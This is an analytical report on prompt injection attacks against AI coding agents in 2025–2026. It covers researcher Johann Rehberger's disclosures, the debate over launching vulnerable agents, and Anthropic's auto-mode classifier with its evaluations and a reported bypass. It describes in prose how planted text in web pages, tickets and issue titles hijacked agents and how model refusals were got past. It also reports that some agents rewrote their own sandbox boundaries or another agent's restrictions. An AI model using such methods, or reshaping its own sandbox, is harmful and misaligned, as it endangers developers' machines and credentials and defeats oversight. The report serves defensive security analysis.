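The August posts are strong evidence that these flaws were widespread. They cover products from large and small companies, including the largest AI companies. Many vendors confirmed the flaws by issuing fixes, and other researchers independently found several of the same ones. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools. Those attacks used legitimate features of the code editors, so fixing the agents' settings files would not have stopped them.

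The posts contain much less about how often an attack would work. Rehberger kept adjusting his text until the attack succeeded. He sometimes describes how reliable attacks seemed, writing for example that they often work at the first try once an agent has reached a hostile page, and that invisible instructions are less dependable. But he doesn't report how many attempts failed. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) built an automated framework, AIShellJack, to test attacks on coding editors more systematically. GitHub's Michael Stepankin also tested Copilot, and The Stack reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best but that he could still trick it reliably.

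Newer models can be considerably harder to exploit. Willison (2026) relayed the result of a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. The agent had explicit instructions to distrust email, and the challenge tested only one agent through one channel, but the result suggests that an exploit that worked in August 2025 is poor evidence that a model released in 2026 is vulnerable.

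Rehberger did not count victims in the series. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that it knew of no exploitation of the Copilot flaw, but CISA wrote the note on 13 August, only a day after Rehberger's post. By the end of the month he was referring to several real cases of criminals exploiting coding agents, but he gave no figures for the harm, and those cases did not necessarily involve the flaws he had found.

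### Publishing flaws that remain open

Publishing the fixed flaws is easy to defend, because users could update and other developers could learn from the mistakes. It is harder to defend for Devin and Jules, since Rehberger published while the attacks still worked, and his posts showed both the weakness and planted text that a criminal could copy. Users couldn't repair a cloud service themselves, and some would never read the blog.

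Rehberger answered that customers could still protect themselves if they knew about the flaws. A company could keep Devin off its internal network and give it no important passwords, but Cognition had shown no sign of telling customers to do so. He had also waited about four months before publishing, in line with the 90 or 120 days that researchers commonly allow. Silence might not have kept the flaws secret anyway, since two or three people often found the same one.

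Publicity has a mixed record of getting flaws fixed. OpenAI in 2023 and xAI in 2024 both changed their products within a day or two, apparently in response to it. Cognition has announced no fix, and Google released Antigravity with the invisible-text weakness months after the post on Jules. Publicity may not be enough when a fix would remove much of what a product does.

There is a good case for telling users about an open flaw after four months without an answer, but a weaker one for publishing the attack text, because users don't need it to protect themselves. Withholding the text might achieve little when a plain request for a "support tool" is enough, but some of Rehberger's attacks took considerable work to get past a model's refusals, and publishing those saves attackers that work. Within about a week of Antigravity's release, he described the problems and the precautions but left out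 the attack text.

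## The argument over launching agents, September 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025 Rehberger showed that a hijacked coding agent could remove another agent's restrictions by rewriting its settings. That December he published "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", an essay on why companies keep releasing agents with such flaws. The title uses a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for the way organisations come to accept unsafe practices because nothing has yet gone wrong.

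Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the core of Rehberger's argument. A language model does not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has written part of its input. Vendors still let its output trigger actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so vendors and customers become less careful, and some stop checking altogether because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

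Few people in the industry dispute that models are unreliable in this way. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's AI security team that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Vendors also let models act, since that is what an agent is for. The contestable part of the essay is its account of how companies think, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has mistaken luck for safety or knows the risk and has decided to take it.

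### The Challenger comparison

Vaughan drew the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Wright (2025) recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* that NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

Like NASA before the Challenger disaster, AI companies have known about their problem for years and have kept going. Each product that does no great damage makes it easier to give the next one more tools. But a year without serious damage is even weaker evidence of safety than a safe shuttle landing was, because an attacker, unlike a faulty O-ring, can wait until an attack is worth the trouble.

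Vendors can fix an agent after launching it, whereas NASA could not repair a shuttle in flight. Anthropic fixed the 2025 leak in Claude Code within eleven days of Rehberger's report. A hijacked agent also tends to harm only one developer or one company, so vendors can learn from small failures. That is a reasonable way to improve a product as long as the failures stay small, but Rehberger's demonstration virus, AgentHopper, suggested how a failure might spread.

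A critic could object that no good news would count against the essay. If a lack of successful attacks proves nothing, it is unclear how a vendor could show that an agent is safe. The answer is probably that a lack of successful attacks is evidence of safety to the extent that attackers have tried, and a vendor can pay skilled people to try.

### Antigravity

Google had released its code editor Antigravity in November 2025, a few weeks before the essay. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the developer, which Rehberger compared to rolling dice. Antigravity also had no approval step for outside services the developer had connected, such as a project tracker. Text planted in a ticket could therefore let an attacker take over the developer's computer. The models often refused to fetch and run a stranger's program, but Rehberger got past the refusals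 of Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He writes on Embrace The Red that such refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

Google started its list of known issues after researchers had begun reporting the flaws. Willison pointed out that listing the flaws made them ineligible for Google's bug bounties, the rewards it pays for reports of flaws.

Antigravity fits the essay in two ways. Google treated the model's output as reliable by letting it assess its own commands, and it accepted dangerous flaws in a released product by listing them as known issues. However, Rehberger guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team. If he was right, the cause was haste or poor communication rather than the slow loosening of standards that Vaughan described. Google kept repairing the editor. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, a notice on the website of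 Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, describes a later flaw, since patched, that let an attacker run code even in the restrictive Strict Mode.

### What Rehberger asks for

Rehberger directs most of his advice at the people who run agents. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reproduces the four recommendations he gave in August 2026:

- run unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox provided by the operating system
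- restrict which outside servers they can contact
- monitor them
- keep home directories, access keys and cloud credentials out of their reach

All of these assume that an attacker will sometimes gain control of the model. Rehberger explained why in an interview with the password-manager company 1Password, published that month as *How prompt injection attacks work* (1P_nick, 2026). He said an operator should expect the model to produce any text and attempt any action, and should build an environment in which the harmful actions fail. For example, a separate program can add the password to a request so that the model never sees it. He considers filters that look for malicious text less dependable. Isolation also limits the damage when an agent makes a mistake without any attacker involved, which he considers an equally real threat.

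Isolation also fails if an agent can alter its own sandbox. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP. Fogel warned that some agents' output had redefined the boundaries of their own sandboxes, much as Copilot could change its own permissions.

Rehberger does not appear to have asked any vendor to delay or withdraw a product, and he did not ask Google to do so with Antigravity. He wanted Google to require a person's approval for consequential actions by default, and he advised developers to consider other editors until Google fixed the flaws. The more mature alternatives he listed were also coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's own Gemini CLI. In the same post he called coding agents "a game changer".

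### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Rehberger spent much of August 2025 asking vendors to require human approval for risky actions. A year later, Anthropic argued that people are bad at approving actions and that software does it better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use auto mode from 14 August unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a classifier instead of the user approves or blocks each action.

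The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for Claude when it finds something suspicious.

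Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they can be critical when something holds their attention. Many have stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. Without a classifier, those users would realistically have no check at all.

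Anthropic then measured how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

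Records from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted production data. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

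In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) worries more about agents that an attacker has tricked than about agents that do damage by accident. The tester study provides little evidence about attackers, who try to make a dangerous command look ordinary. Anthropic therefore commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attacks succeeded.

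Auto mode contributed only a little to that zero, because the models had already learned to resist these attacks on their own. With the permission checks off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If all three models faced the full set, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Anthropic cautioned that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also noted that the Trajectory Labs test left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions, and that OpenAI had since updated its reviewer. In another exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened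 it. Anthropic warned against reading the 7% as a rate for ordinary use, because Apollo had designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, was less guarded in conversation and had told Willison in public that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison accepted that auto mode was better than repeated requests for approval, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands had got through and asked for more independent confirmation. He could not see how any version of auto mode would catch a malicious software package if the agent was following a project's own instructions to use it.

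Even so, Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack its product and had published what they found, including the misses. It had not inferred safety from a lack of incidents, the reasoning that Rehberger's essay describes.

### Zero in 720 and four in five

Within three weeks of the announcement, Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to execute an attacker's code in 60–80% of a small sample of runs. According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

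The two results look contradictory. Rehberger ran each of his three variants of the attack only five times, so his success rates are uncertain. Four successes in five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% for the true rate, and three in five give about 15% to 95%. Pooling the variants gives ten or eleven successes in fifteen runs and an interval of roughly 38% to 92%, although the variants may have different true rates.

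The true success rate could also be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^720. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, since a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4%.

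Even the bottom of Rehberger's widest range is well above 4%, so the difference is not due to luck but to what the tests measured. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the newer ones, so its zero measures how well the new models resist a fixed set of old attacks. Rehberger targeted the current system, and his percentage covers only attacks he had already got to work, leaving out any ideas he discarded. Neither number is the chance that a particular user will be attacked successfully, which also depends on how many attackers are willing to do this work and whom they target.

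He had described both sides of this in the 1Password interview, published a week before his result became public. He compared agents to self-driving cars and thought they should become harder to fool than people. But attackers, unlike roads, change their tactics to suit the target, so he was optimistic but "not 100% percent convinced".

Rehberger's attack was also of a different kind from those in the test. Willison added a correction to his post on 30 August, after a reader pointed out that this was not classic prompt injection. The attacker had exploited the environment in which Claude was working, and Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Anthropic's claim about prompt injection therefore still holds in a narrow sense, but the distinction matters little to a user whose computer is running an attacker's program. A scanner that looks for injected instructions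 would also detect little in such an attack.

Anthropic's answer, "working as designed", is defensible if it meant that auto mode lowers risk without promising to stop every attack, which is what its caveats mean. A reader of the essay would also expect such an answer, since NASA had come to classify damage to the O-rings as an acceptable risk. On 22 October, eight weeks after Rehberger's result, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published figures covered only Claude Code.

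A developer can run auto mode inside a sandbox, so Anthropic's product is compatible with Rehberger's advice, but Anthropic and Rehberger disagree about what is good enough as a default. Anthropic compared auto mode with a tired user clicking "approve", and auto mode did much better. Its announcement includes no test against Rehberger's standard, an isolated machine that holds no secrets. Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise turn the checks off. Rehberger has the stronger argument when an unattended agent reads strangers' material and can reach valuable credentials, and Willison agreed with him that only a sandbox is safe in that case.

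### Attacks by real attackers

The practical importance of these techniques depends on whether criminals use them. In an April 2026 post, Google examined how widely malicious actors had used prompt injection. Its researchers searched stored copies of public websites for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reported. The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

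Most of what they found was harmless, such as pranks, attempts to keep AI agents off a site, and text meant to raise a site's ranking in AI search results. A few pages tried to make an agent send out private data or destroy files. daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild* reports that malicious cases grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google said it saw few advanced attacks and concluded that criminals had not yet used researchers' published methods at scale.

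All of these are attempts, and a hostile page in an archive does not show that any agent read or obeyed it. The search may also have missed many attempts, because it looked for known patterns on public websites and did not cover social media, email or private documents. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, but this does not show that the tools had harmed anyone.

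Attackers went further in at least one case, Clinejection, which Rehberger named in the 1Password interview. They used the title of a GitHub issue to hijack an AI agent that was processing the issue, exposing whatever secrets the agent could reach. Rehberger recognised it as the kind of attack he had described in the Month of AI Bugs, but he gave no figure for the damage.

Willison had predicted "a challenger disaster" in coding agent security for 2026, and in August he still hoped to be proved wrong. The documented harm is small for a weakness that OpenAI has known about since 2022, as vendors can fairly point out. But this is poor evidence that the defences work, because Google's search suggests that few criminals had seriously tried to exploit the weakness by early 2026.
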